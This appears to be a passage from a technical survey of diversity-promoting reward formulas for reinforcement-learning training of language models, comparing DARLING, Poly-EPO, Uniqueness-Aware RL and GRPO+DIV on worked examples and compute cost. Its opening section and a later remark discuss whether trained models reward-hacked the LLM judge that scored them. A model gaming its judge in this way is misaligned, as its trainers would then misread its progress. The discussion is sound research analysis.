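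The failure to broaden the approaches is the better-supported part of this result. Each of the three judge-trained models has only one reported run, but all three fall below GRPO's average over seeds by at least two of GRPO's standard deviations.

The evidence for reward hacking is weaker. A model that exploited a judge should score well with that judge, but Qwen's count rose only slightly above GRPO's in one run, hardly changed in another and fell in the third. Two judges' counts can also differ this much when neither judge was used in training. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Claude Sonnet 5 on the original model (2.30 against 2.13), but fewer on the model trained with DIVER's word-overlap reward (1.52 against 1.76). This is the same reversal as between GPT-5.2 and Qwen on the judge-trained models, and the gap of 0.24 is about as large as the gaps there (0.22 to 0.29).

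The reversal may therefore reflect how GPT-5.2 judges the output of models trained with diversity bonuses, rather than anything the model learned about Qwen. The comparison with Claude covers the models trained on surface measures but not the judge-trained ones. Claude's counts for those models would help separate the two explanations.

### Why other judge-based methods report gains

These results seem to conflict with the pass@k gains that Hu and colleagues reported for Uniqueness-Aware Reinforcement Learning and that Orney and colleagues reported for Poly-EPO. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the apparent conflict.

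| | Uniqueness-Aware RL | Poly-EPO | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 4 billion | 3 billion |
| Judge | 32 or 72 billion | 4 billion | 35 billion |
| Responses that the judge clusters | The whole group | The whole group, with a separate cluster for nonsense | Correct responses only |
| Effect of the verdict | Shrinks the advantage of common strategies | Multiplies the accuracy of a set by its diversity | Adds a bonus to a correct answer |
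| Main test | pass@k | pass@k | Number of approaches |

The tests may explain most of the apparent conflict. In the linear run by Lee and colleagues, pass@32 rose from 64.4% to 66.2% compared with GRPO, while the number of approaches fell from 1.79 to 1.49. So pass@k can rise slightly while the range of methods narrows. A model can improve by carrying out its usual method more reliably on problems it previously solved only by luck.

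Hu and colleagues counted the solution methods a model used on 20 AIME problems, but that count can rise simply because the model gets more attempts right. Lee and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of correct solutions at 16, which restricted their test to problems that every version of the model can solve fairly often. Training might reduce the number of methods the model uses on those problems and still help it find new ones on harder problems.

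The strength of the reward may also matter. Lee and colleagues used each method's official code for any settings they didn't list. If these included DIVER's usual limit, the judge's bonus added at most 0.065 to the 1 point for a correct answer. A bonus this small has little influence in a group with both right and wrong answers, which would explain why even Qwen's count barely moved. Uniqueness-Aware RL instead scales the advantage, so its judge can greatly reduce how strongly training reinforces a common method.

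Lee and colleagues acknowledge that model size is another possible cause, since they tested judge rewards at only one scale. A 3-billion-parameter model may be capable of few workable alternatives to its usual method, and a reward can reinforce an alternative only if the model sometimes samples it and carries it out correctly.

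## Whether the measure or the reward formula produces the gains

DARLING, Uniqueness-Aware RL and Poly-EPO each have their own way of clustering responses and their own formula for turning the clusters into advantages. When one of them beats GRPO, either part could be responsible. We can see what the formula contributes by changing it while keeping the clusters fixed.

### One partition, four reward formulas

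Suppose every measure sorts the eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0 into two groups by method. Seven attempts use the quadratic formula, and five of those are correct. The other attempt uses factoring and is correct.

For this partition, DARLING's product of correctness and diversity gave advantages of −0.07 for a correct quadratic attempt, +0.79 for factoring and −0.21 for a wrong attempt. Li and colleagues also normalise the diversity score to between 0 and 1. The share is already in that range, so I leave it unchanged.

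In Uniqueness-Aware RL, Hu and colleagues start from the finished GRPO advantage and shrink it:

advantage = GRPO advantage / (cluster size)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the quadratic attempts keep a seventh of their usual advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, and factoring keeps all of its +0.58.

Poly-EPO scores every possible set of four attempts by its accuracy times its diversity. Orney and colleagues then define a response's advantage as

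advantage = average score of the sets that contain the response − average score of all sets

Half of the 70 sets include factoring. Their average accuracy is 0.786 and their diversity is 0.5, so they score 0.393 on average. The other half have an average accuracy of 0.714 and a diversity of 0.25, so they score 0.179 on average. The average over all sets is 0.286, which gives factoring an advantage of 0.393 − 0.286 = +0.107.

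A correct quadratic attempt belongs to 15 sets with factoring, which score 0.417 on average, and 20 without it, which average 0.188. All 35 scores again average 0.286, so the attempt's advantage is exactly zero. The attempt makes its sets more accurate, but it also takes a place that factoring could have filled, and here the two effects cancel. For a wrong quadratic attempt, the sets average 0.333 with factoring and 0.156 without it. The average over all 35 is 0.232, which gives an advantage of −0.054.

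The fourth formula comes from a comparison model that Orney and colleagues call GRPO+DIV. It adds a bonus to the correctness score:

reward = correctness + λ × (N / cluster size − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the group size. The fraction is 0.02 for the quadratic attempts and 1 for factoring. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1.01 for a correct quadratic attempt, 1.50 for factoring and 0.01 for a wrong attempt, with a mean of 0.82. GRPO+DIV doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

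| Formula | Each correct quadratic attempt | Factoring | Each wrong quadratic attempt | All five correct quadratic attempts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +2.89 |
| DARLING | −0.07 | +0.79 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL, α = 1 | +0.08 | +0.58 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Poly-EPO | 0 | +0.11 | −0.05 | 0 |
| GRPO+DIV, λ = 0.5 | +0.19 | +0.68 | −0.81 | +0.94 |

The rows use different scales, so only signs and ratios are comparable. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Hu and colleagues use, largely cancel any constant factor in the size of the updates.

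DARLING is the only reward formula here that makes correct quadratic attempts less likely. It penalizes wrong ones three times as heavily, so a model that keeps using the quadratic formula should still learn to use it more accurately.

The last column is relevant to the drift towards common solutions that Lochab and colleagues described. Under GRPO, the five correct quadratic attempts together get five times as much reinforcement as factoring. GRPO+DIV with λ = 0.5 reduces this to 1.4 times, which slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. Uniqueness-Aware RL reduces it to 0.7 times with α = 1, but only to 1.9 times with α = 0.5. A trainer who sets λ or α too low could therefore wrongly blame the judge for the remaining drift.

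### When the rare method fails

The formulas differ even more if the factoring attempt is wrong and everything else stays the same.

| Formula | Each correct quadratic attempt | Failed factoring | Each wrong quadratic attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| DARLING | +0.05 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL, α = 1 | +0.11 | −1.29 | −0.18 |
| Poly-EPO | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
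| GRPO+DIV, λ = 0.5 | +0.31 | −0.20 | −0.69 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL penalizes the failed factoring attempt seven times as much as a failed quadratic attempt. The weight that keeps the full reward for rare successes also keeps the full penalty for rare mistakes, while reducing the penalty for common ones. A model that is still learning a second method will fail with it often, so these penalties could teach the model to avoid the method before it starts to work.

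Poly-EPO instead reinforces the failed factoring attempt, even more than a correct quadratic attempt. Orney and colleagues intend this and attribute it partly to the covariance between accuracy and diversity across sets, which their formula includes. But in this group, every set that contains factoring has the same diversity, so the covariance across those sets is zero. The failed attempt has a positive advantage because it shares credit with the correct attempts in its set.

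With GRPO+DIV, the failed attempt here gets a positive advantage only if λ is above about 0.73. Orney and colleagues show that the required λ rises with the model's success rate. At λ = 0.5, no wrong answer can get a positive advantage once the model is right more than half the time.

How a reward treats wrong answers can affect results even without a distinctness measure. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) changes GRPO's reward to penalize correct responses that are already likely under the model, and makes a separate change that applies only to incorrect responses. Each change improved pass@k on its own, and the combination did best. Some of the gain from Uniqueness-Aware RL might therefore come from its milder treatment of common mistakes. Applying the cluster weight only to correct attempts would test this.

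### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If all eight attempts are correct, their GRPO advantages are all zero. Uniqueness-Aware RL divides these advantages by cluster size, so they stay at zero and the group provides no training signal, however the judge clusters the attempts. The other formulas still give the factoring attempt a positive advantage (+0.75 under DARLING, +0.13 under Poly-EPO and +0.43 under GRPO+DIV) and each attempt that uses the quadratic formula a small negative one.

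If all eight are wrong, every reward under DARLING and every set score under Poly-EPO is zero, and Uniqueness-Aware RL again has nothing to scale. Only GRPO+DIV still rewards difference, giving the factoring attempt the same +0.43. This encourages the model to try something new on problems it can't solve, but it also rewards unusual nonsense. Orney and colleagues don't describe an equivalent of Poly-EPO's cluster 100 for GRPO+DIV, so under the formula as written, a single guess would be alone in its cluster and earn the full bonus.

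Groups in which every attempt uses the same method become common as variety falls. In these groups, GRPO+DIV behaves like ordinary GRPO, and Uniqueness-Aware RL with α = 1 provides an eighth of its usual training signal. Both still train the model towards correct answers, as does Poly-EPO, but DARLING provides no training signal.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage within a group by the same number, so their signs and ratios stay the same. DARLING's advantages of −0.07, +0.79 and −0.21 become −0.24, +2.59 and −0.71. The division does change how much each group counts relative to the others. If half the responses to a prompt score 2.00 and the rest 2.02, their advantages are ±0.01 without the division and ±1 with it.

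Li and colleagues leave the division out because it amplifies noise. They treat a reward as the true value of a response plus a random error. When the true values are nearly equal, most of the spread in rewards is error, and the division enlarges it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of the right update. If nothing else changes, a prompt with a quarter of the reward variance has four times the minimum error.

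The division can also cancel the weight of an added bonus, as with DSDR's weight of 0.001 in groups where every answer was correct. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same effect for groups whose answers all agree, whether or not they are right. The weight λ scales both the bonuses' deviations from their mean and their standard deviation, so it cancels. In groups where the answers differ, λ generally does not cancel.

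*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds the same cancellation in groups where every attempt fails. It studies agents that received an extra reward for prediction and whose training collapsed into behaviour that was optimal for that reward. If GRPO+DIV used the division, the only factoring attempt in a group of eight failures would have an advantage of +2.65 at almost any λ. A correct factoring attempt in the original group would have only +1.37 with λ = 0.5.

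*SetPO* (2026) avoids this cancellation by adding the diversity score after GRPO has computed the advantage:

new advantage = base advantage + λ × diversity score

When all answers are equally good, the base advantage is zero and λ still sets the size of the update.

A multiplied diversity score can also disappear when every correct response in a group has the same score. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation cancels this shared factor, because the factor scales the reward differences and the standard deviation equally. For example, four clusters of two give every response a DARLING diversity of 6/7, while two clusters of four give every response 4/7. The more varied group has a larger influence on training without the division, but with it both groups produce the same advantages as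 ordinary GRPO if their correctness scores match.

The division can also change the probabilities that training settles on. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect for a diversity bonus in an idealised case where two answers keep some probability. With groups of four, the better answer settles at 87.5% of the probability without the division and 68.6% with it. With groups of eight, the figures are 79.2% and 71.3%. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the division came within one percentage point of the predicted figure for each group size.

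### DARLING with and without the division

Li and colleagues tested the division in open-ended chat, using three rewards on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rates in the table are adjusted for length.

| Diversity reward | Distinct responses, with division | Distinct responses, without | Win rate, with division | Win rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (quality only) | 2.08 | 2.28 | 48.7% | 52.6% |
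| Unique four-grams | 2.79 | 3.59 | 48.5% | 53.8% |
| Classifier | 3.35 | 5.49 | 51.6% | 55.2% |

Training with the classifier produced 0.56 more distinct responses than training with four-grams when the reward formula included the division, and 1.90 more when it didn't. With the classifier, dropping the division added 2.14 distinct responses, more than switching from four-grams to the classifier did in either case.

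The classifier with the division also did worse than four-grams without it (3.35 against 3.59). If two groups had each published one of these runs, a reader comparing them would have concluded that counting four-grams was the better measure.

Dropping the division also accounted for much of DARLING's gain in quality. DARLING's win rate was 6.4 points above that of ordinary GRPO, but dropping the division alone raised the quality-only model's win rate by 3.8 points. On creative-writing prompts, the classifier model's win rate was 69.7% with the division and 68.8% without it, a difference well within the error margins. The measure and the formula both matter, but these are single runs, and the benchmark uses the same labels as the classifier.

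In mathematics, dropping the division made almost no difference to quality-only GRPO. Average pass@1 was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it, and pass@128 was 53.4% both times. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is a correct-or-wrong score without noise. The division's effect on the baseline therefore can't explain DARLING's gains over GRPO in mathematics. But DARLING's own mathematics reward includes a classifier's verdicts, which contain errors, and Li and colleagues don't compare results with and without the division for that reward.

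Leaving out the division can also cause problems when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trains small Qwen models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Over five runs, an average of 76.3% of responses were correctly formatted with GRPO, and 0% without the division. Standardising each reward separately before combining them raised the share to 80.7% and gave the highest accuracy.

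### Adding or multiplying

Li and colleagues similarly tested adding the quality and diversity scores instead of multiplying them. They standardised both scores first because the one with the larger range could otherwise dominate the sum.

| Combination | Distinct responses | Adjusted win rate | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added after standardising | 5.23 | 53.2% | 69.2% |
| Multiplied (DARLING) | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

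The difference in distinct responses is small compared with the effect of the division. Li and colleagues prefer multiplication mainly because it doesn't require setting weights or matching scales.

The additive result suggests that amplified noise, their explanation of what the division does, may be only part of the problem. If they standardised the two scores within each group, they divided each by its own standard deviation, which should also amplify noise. Yet the model kept 5.23 distinct responses, compared with 3.35 when they divided the product. Separate standardisation guarantees diversity an equal share of the reward, whereas in a product its influence depends on how much the quality scores vary.

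Chat has few plainly wrong answers, so the test doesn't show that adding the scores is safe in mathematics. The failed factoring attempt would have standardised scores of −1.29 for quality and +2.65 for diversity, for a total of +1.35, while a correct quadratic attempt would get only +0.40. Multiplying quality by diversity gives the failed attempt no reward.

### Poly-EPO and a bonus based on the same clusters

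Orney and colleagues provide the best test of the formula on its own. Poly-EPO and GRPO+DIV use the same 4-billion-parameter judge and clustering instructions. They trained both on Polaris-53k, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on six other sets of problems.

Poly-EPO's lead in pass@k grew as k increased, and the untrained model began to overtake GRPO and GRPO+DIV at k = 32. During training, the average number of strategies among correct responses fell under GRPO after about 200 steps, stayed roughly level under GRPO+DIV and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. For much of the run, both diversity methods found at least one correct answer on more of the training problems than GRPO did.

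The two models therefore learned different things from the same kind of clusters. A judge's verdicts are evidently not enough to preserve variety if the reward formula uses them poorly. One reason may be that GRPO weakens certain diversity bonuses, as Gao and colleagues proved, although their proof concerns pairwise distances and GRPO+DIV's bonus has a different form.

It is less certain how much of the gap comes from set-level training. Orney and colleagues don't state the value of λ for GRPO+DIV, and a small value would make GRPO+DIV nearly the same as GRPO. The bonus also falls steeply with cluster size. A response in a cluster of two gets a bonus of 0.43, while its DARLING diversity score would be 0.86. A different λ or a gentler bonus might have narrowed the gap.

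The training losses differ too. The GRPO baseline divides each response's loss by that response's length, so a token in a 500-token response counts twice as much as one in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. Poly-EPO divides every response's loss by the same maximum length, so tokens in both responses count equally. This change could affect accuracy and response length even without a diversity reward.

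The strategy counts also come from the judge that supplied the reward, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge. Pass@k doesn't have this weakness, and neither does the point at which responses to the same prompt first differ, which came earlier under Poly-EPO than under GRPO. In majority voting, Poly-EPO's votes were spread over more answers, but the winning answer was right at least as often as with the other methods.

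A smaller experiment avoids most doubts about the measure. Orney and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on their polynomial task, where two answers count as different whenever x or y differs, so a judge's preferences are unlikely to explain the increase in different answers. GRPO soon settled on a single successful answer. Across this task and one on multiplication methods, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. But the experiment compares Poly-EPO only with GRPO, so GRPO+DIV or DARLING's product might have done just as well.

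### Comparing measures fairly

A comparison of measures should use the same reward formula throughout, including the quality gate, the division by the standard deviation and the treatment of response length. It should also use the same starting model, prompts, group size and amount of training. Albalak and colleagues' comparison of embeddings with a classifier met neither condition.

Comparing measures under the same reward formula can still be unfair if their scores have different ranges. In the invented example from earlier, the embeddings of quadratic attempts have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.7 with factoring. The average distance from the group is 0.13 for a quadratic attempt and 0.30 for factoring. Used in DARLING's product, these distances give the correct quadratic attempts an advantage of +0.01 and factoring +0.18, while the classifier's verdicts gave −0.07 and +0.79. The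 embedding ranks the attempts in the same order, but its reward favors factoring by a smaller margin. A fair test would rescale the scores, or try several weights for each measure and compare the best results.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* comes close to a controlled comparison, because its ablation replaces the four-feature reward with embedding distance and otherwise keeps the method. After reinforcement learning, the embedding version's average score on the four features was lower than before. However, the four-feature version was trained to raise this same score, and the embedding distances covered a much narrower range than the feature scores can. An independent test of variety and a stronger weight on distance would make the comparison fairer.

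Another control would be to randomly shuffle the cluster labels within each group. The cluster sizes, and so the range of possible bonuses, would stay the same, but the labels would no longer depend on the method each response used. If the model improved as much with shuffled labels as with the judge's, the gain would come from the formula.

Testing the formula requires the opposite comparison, in which the formula changes but the judge and clusters stay the same. Poly-EPO would need to be compared with DARLING's product and with GRPO+DIV at several values of λ, all with the same loss. Set-level training can also work without a distinctness measure. *SPIRAL* (2026) computes advantages from sets in the same way as Poly-EPO, but its objective has no diversity function. Removing the diversity factor from Poly-EPO would be a less useful control, because each set's score would then be its accuracy.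 With eight rollouts and sets of four, every advantage would be one seventh of GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation, so the method would be GRPO without that division and with smaller updates.

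## What each measure costs to compute

Measures that work equally well under the same reward formula may differ greatly in how much compute they need, which matters because the program has to score every group before it can update the model. Li and colleagues considered an LLM judge more flexible than the alternatives, but rejected it for DARLING because they thought it would take too much compute in online training, where the model keeps generating new responses to score. Orney and colleagues reply that many training pipelines already run judges, for example to grade proofs, and that Poly-EPO needs only one judge call per prompt.

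The two sides disagree partly because they would use a judge differently. Li and colleagues tested judges that compare one pair of responses at a time and reason briefly before each verdict. For a group of eight, such a judge would need 28 calls and would read every response seven times. Poly-EPO's judge reads the whole group in a single call, so each response is read once and the objection is much weaker.

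A team that already hosts a judge can send it more requests without building anything new, but those requests still use computation. In mathematics, a program can check the answers, so the diversity judge may be the only judge in the pipeline. Hu and colleagues list the judge's extra computation as a limitation of their method.

### The work in one batch

Poly-EPO trains on batches of 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, 1,024 rollouts in total. The table shows the work each measure needs for such a batch, and for one with 64 rollouts per prompt. Its figures are for rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens, DARLING's limit in mathematics.

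| Measure | 8 rollouts per prompt | 64 rollouts per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unique n-grams | One pass over 1,024 responses | One pass over 8,192 responses |
| Embedding distance | 1,024 encodings | 8,192 encodings |
| Pairwise classifier | 3,584 pairs | 258,048 pairs |
| Judge, one call per prompt | 128 calls of up to 65,536 tokens | 128 calls of up to 524,288 tokens |

For n-grams, a program reads the text once and records in a hash table which responses contain each sequence. The work grows in proportion to the number of tokens and needs no GPU. Embedding distance requires comparing every pair of responses, but each comparison takes very little time once the vectors are computed.

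The pairwise classifier is the most sensitive to group size. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt multiplies the number of responses by 8 and the number of pairs by 72, from 28 to 2,016. The number of judge calls stays the same, but the larger group may not fit in the judge's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When Hu and colleagues train Qwen3-8B, even eight rollouts can total about 164,000 tokens, but their judge, Qwen3-32B, supports about 131,000. Groups in which most rollouts stop early would still fit.

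Poly-EPO also saves work by labelling the rollouts before forming sets. Each rollout belongs to 35 of the 70 sets, so a judge that rated every set separately would process each rollout 35 times.

### Estimating the arithmetic

The number of calls says little about cost, because a judge can have hundreds of times as many parameters as a classifier. A common rule of thumb is that a network performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or generates, and about six for each token it trains on. Generating a rollout and training on it therefore takes about eight operations per parameter per token. Relative to this, the scorer adds

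extra cost = (times the scorer reads each rollout × scorer's parameters) / (4 × parameters of the model in training)

This estimate leaves out the compute for the judge's written output and for attention, the step in which a network relates each token to earlier ones.

| Scorer | Model in training | Times it reads each rollout | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-million encoder (*DRA-GRPO*) | 1.5 billion | 1 | 0.6% |
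| 150-million classifier, all pairs (Li and colleagues, chat) | 8 billion | 7 | 3% |
| 4-billion judge (Orney and colleagues) | 4 billion | 1 | 25% |
| 32-billion judge (Hu and colleagues) | 8 billion | 1 | 100% |
| 4-billion classifier, all pairs (Li and colleagues, mathematics) | 4 billion | 7 | 175% |
| 72-billion judge (Hu and colleagues) | 7 billion | 1 | 257% |

For chat, the estimate supports DARLING's choice of a classifier, which adds about 3% to the compute used to generate the rollouts and train on them. The 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores quality adds about 25%, and a pairwise judge with 70 billion parameters would add about 1,530%.

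In mathematics, by contrast, DARLING's 4-billion-parameter classifier needs seven times as many operations as Poly-EPO's judge, which is the same size, if it processes every pair of solutions as one joined input. But Li and colleagues describe joined input only for the chat classifier. The mathematics classifier started as an embedding model, so it could encode each solution once and compare the resulting vectors. The extra computation would then be about 25%, the same as for the judge.

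The size of the judge therefore affects compute more than the choice between a judge and a classifier. Hu and colleagues run their judge without training it, which avoids the six operations per parameter that training would take, but a 72-billion-parameter judge still takes more compute than everything else in the estimate combined.

### Attention, output and memory

An estimate that ignores attention understates the compute a judge needs, because each token in a long input has more earlier tokens to attend to. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions each. When it processes 65,536 tokens, attention takes about 19 billion operations per token on average, compared with 8 billion for the parameters. Including attention for both the judge and the model in training raises the judge's extra compute from 25% to about 66%. With rollouts of 4,096 tokens, the limit in Poly-EPO's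 mathematics runs, it is about 48%. These figures assume that every rollout reaches the limit.

Operation counts can also make a judge seem slower than it is. A GPU processes thousands of input tokens at once, but it generates a response one token at a time and spends much of the generation time fetching the model's weights from memory. An operation therefore usually takes less time when reading than when generating, so a judge that generates very little text may account for a smaller share of the running time than of the operation count.

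This advantage shrinks when the judge writes more, as it does in the first of Hu and colleagues' three stages. The other two stages take only short text as input, but they raise the number of calls for 128 prompts from 128 to 384, and each stage can start only after the previous one finishes.

A judge can also need a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter judge take up 144 GB, slightly more than the 141 GB on one Nvidia H200. The weights of a 4-billion-parameter judge take up 8 GB, but Qwen3-4B needs about another 5 GB to store its intermediate results for a call of 32,768 tokens. The intermediate results for 128 such calls at once would take up over 600 GB, more than the total memory of the four H200s in Poly-EPO's main run, so the program would have to process the calls in smaller batches.

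A judge on another company's servers uses no local memory. Orney and colleagues used Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash this way to cluster multiplication methods in a smaller experiment. In their main run of 850 steps, the judge could read up to 3.6 billion tokens of rollouts. Reading that many would cost about $360 at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, or about $3,600 at $1 per million.

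### Reported timings

Neither side of the dispute gives a running time for a judge. The clearest timings come from *DRA-GRPO*, which uses a small encoder. On four A100 GPUs, the encoder increased the time per training step from about 84 seconds to about 90, which the paper reports as roughly 6%, though the rounded times give 7%. The full run of 500 steps took 12.5 hours and cost an estimated $55. The encoder accounted for about 50 minutes of that time, or less than $4.

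The measured increase is more than ten times the 0.6% estimated from the encoder's parameters. Splitting the text into tokens, moving data and making other GPUs wait all take time without adding many operations. For small scorers, this overhead may take longer than the arithmetic, so DARLING's chat classifier could also add more than 3% to the running time.

Memory use rose by only 1.4%, from 38.77 to 39.34 GB per GPU, but each A100 had 40 GB, so a 4-billion-parameter scorer wouldn't have fitted in the remaining memory without changes to the setup.

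*DRA-GRPO* also timed two ways of combining the distances. Summing the cosines took 44 microseconds per prompt, and the log-determinant took 1,574. The paper gives this 35-fold difference as a reason to prefer the sum, but the log-determinant would still take only 0.2 seconds for 128 prompts.

It also warns that the log-determinant scales badly, because the program computes a new determinant with each response left out. A standard identity avoids this extra work:

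log [det(M) / det(M without response i)] = −log (entry i on the diagonal of the inverse of M)

Inverting the matrix M once therefore gives the value for every response. This also works for the bonus in DQO, the determinant method, where M is the similarity matrix plus the identity matrix. Even for a group of 64, the inversion takes very little compute compared with encoding the responses.

### The cost of labels

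A classifier also needs labelled pairs before training starts. Li and colleagues avoided most of this labelling for chat by reusing NoveltyBench's human labels. Labelling all 1,100 pairs would take one person about 37 hours, assuming two minutes per pair. Pairs of long mathematical solutions would take longer, and a second labeller would double the total hours.

Labels from a language model need little human time, and the number needed doesn't grow with the length of the training run. DARLING's mathematics run uses 10,000 problems, eight rollouts per problem and ten passes through the data, or 800,000 rollouts in total. Labelling 10,000 pairs to train the classifier would require Llama-3.3-70B to process 20,000 solutions, one fortieth as many as clustering every rollout during training. Later runs can reuse the classifier as long as the criterion still applies.

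### Ways to reduce the cost

Some groups don't need scoring. Uniqueness-Aware RL gets no training signal from groups whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, so the program can skip the judge for those groups. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight attempts are entirely correct. DARLING and Poly-EPO can skip groups in which every attempt is wrong, but they still need clusters when every attempt is correct.

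Scoring only the correct rollouts saves more. If half the rollouts are correct, an average of 7 of the 28 pairs contain two correct ones. But this can change the reward. In the group of eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0, leaving out the two failures cuts the number of pairs from 28 to 15 but raises the DARLING diversity score of a correct quadratic-formula attempt from 1/7 to 1/5. To leave DARLING's rewards unchanged, the program can skip only pairs in which both attempts are wrong, which saves one comparison here. Poly-EPO also needs labels for failed attempts, because a failed attempt can add a strategy to its set.

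A pairwise classifier can also compare each new response with one representative of each existing cluster, as NoveltyBench does. If the eight attempts arrive in order, six match the first and the factoring attempt matches nothing, which takes seven comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter mathematics classifier, the extra computation would fall from 175% to about 44%. But if all eight responses used different methods, the program would still need all 28 comparisons. It also can't run all the comparisons for a prompt at once, because the comparisons for each response depend on the clusters already formed.

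The program can divide a larger group of rollouts into subgroups. Dividing 64 rollouts into eight subgroups of eight reduces the number of pairs from 2,016 to 224, and each judge call is more likely to fit in the context window. But a method that appears once in each subgroup would look unique every time, even though the full group contains it eight times.

A trainer can also run the scorer while the model is still generating responses to other prompts. This takes the same amount of computation but reduces waiting if the scorer has its own GPUs or enough spare capacity. For example, if generation takes 60 seconds, scoring 15 and training 30, a step takes 105 seconds when they run in sequence. If all but the last 2 seconds of scoring overlap with generation, the step takes 92 seconds. An encoder can start on each response as soon as it is complete, and a pairwise classifier can start once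 two responses to a prompt are ready. A judge that clusters the whole group has to wait for all eight responses, so less of its work can overlap with generation when a few responses take much longer than the rest.
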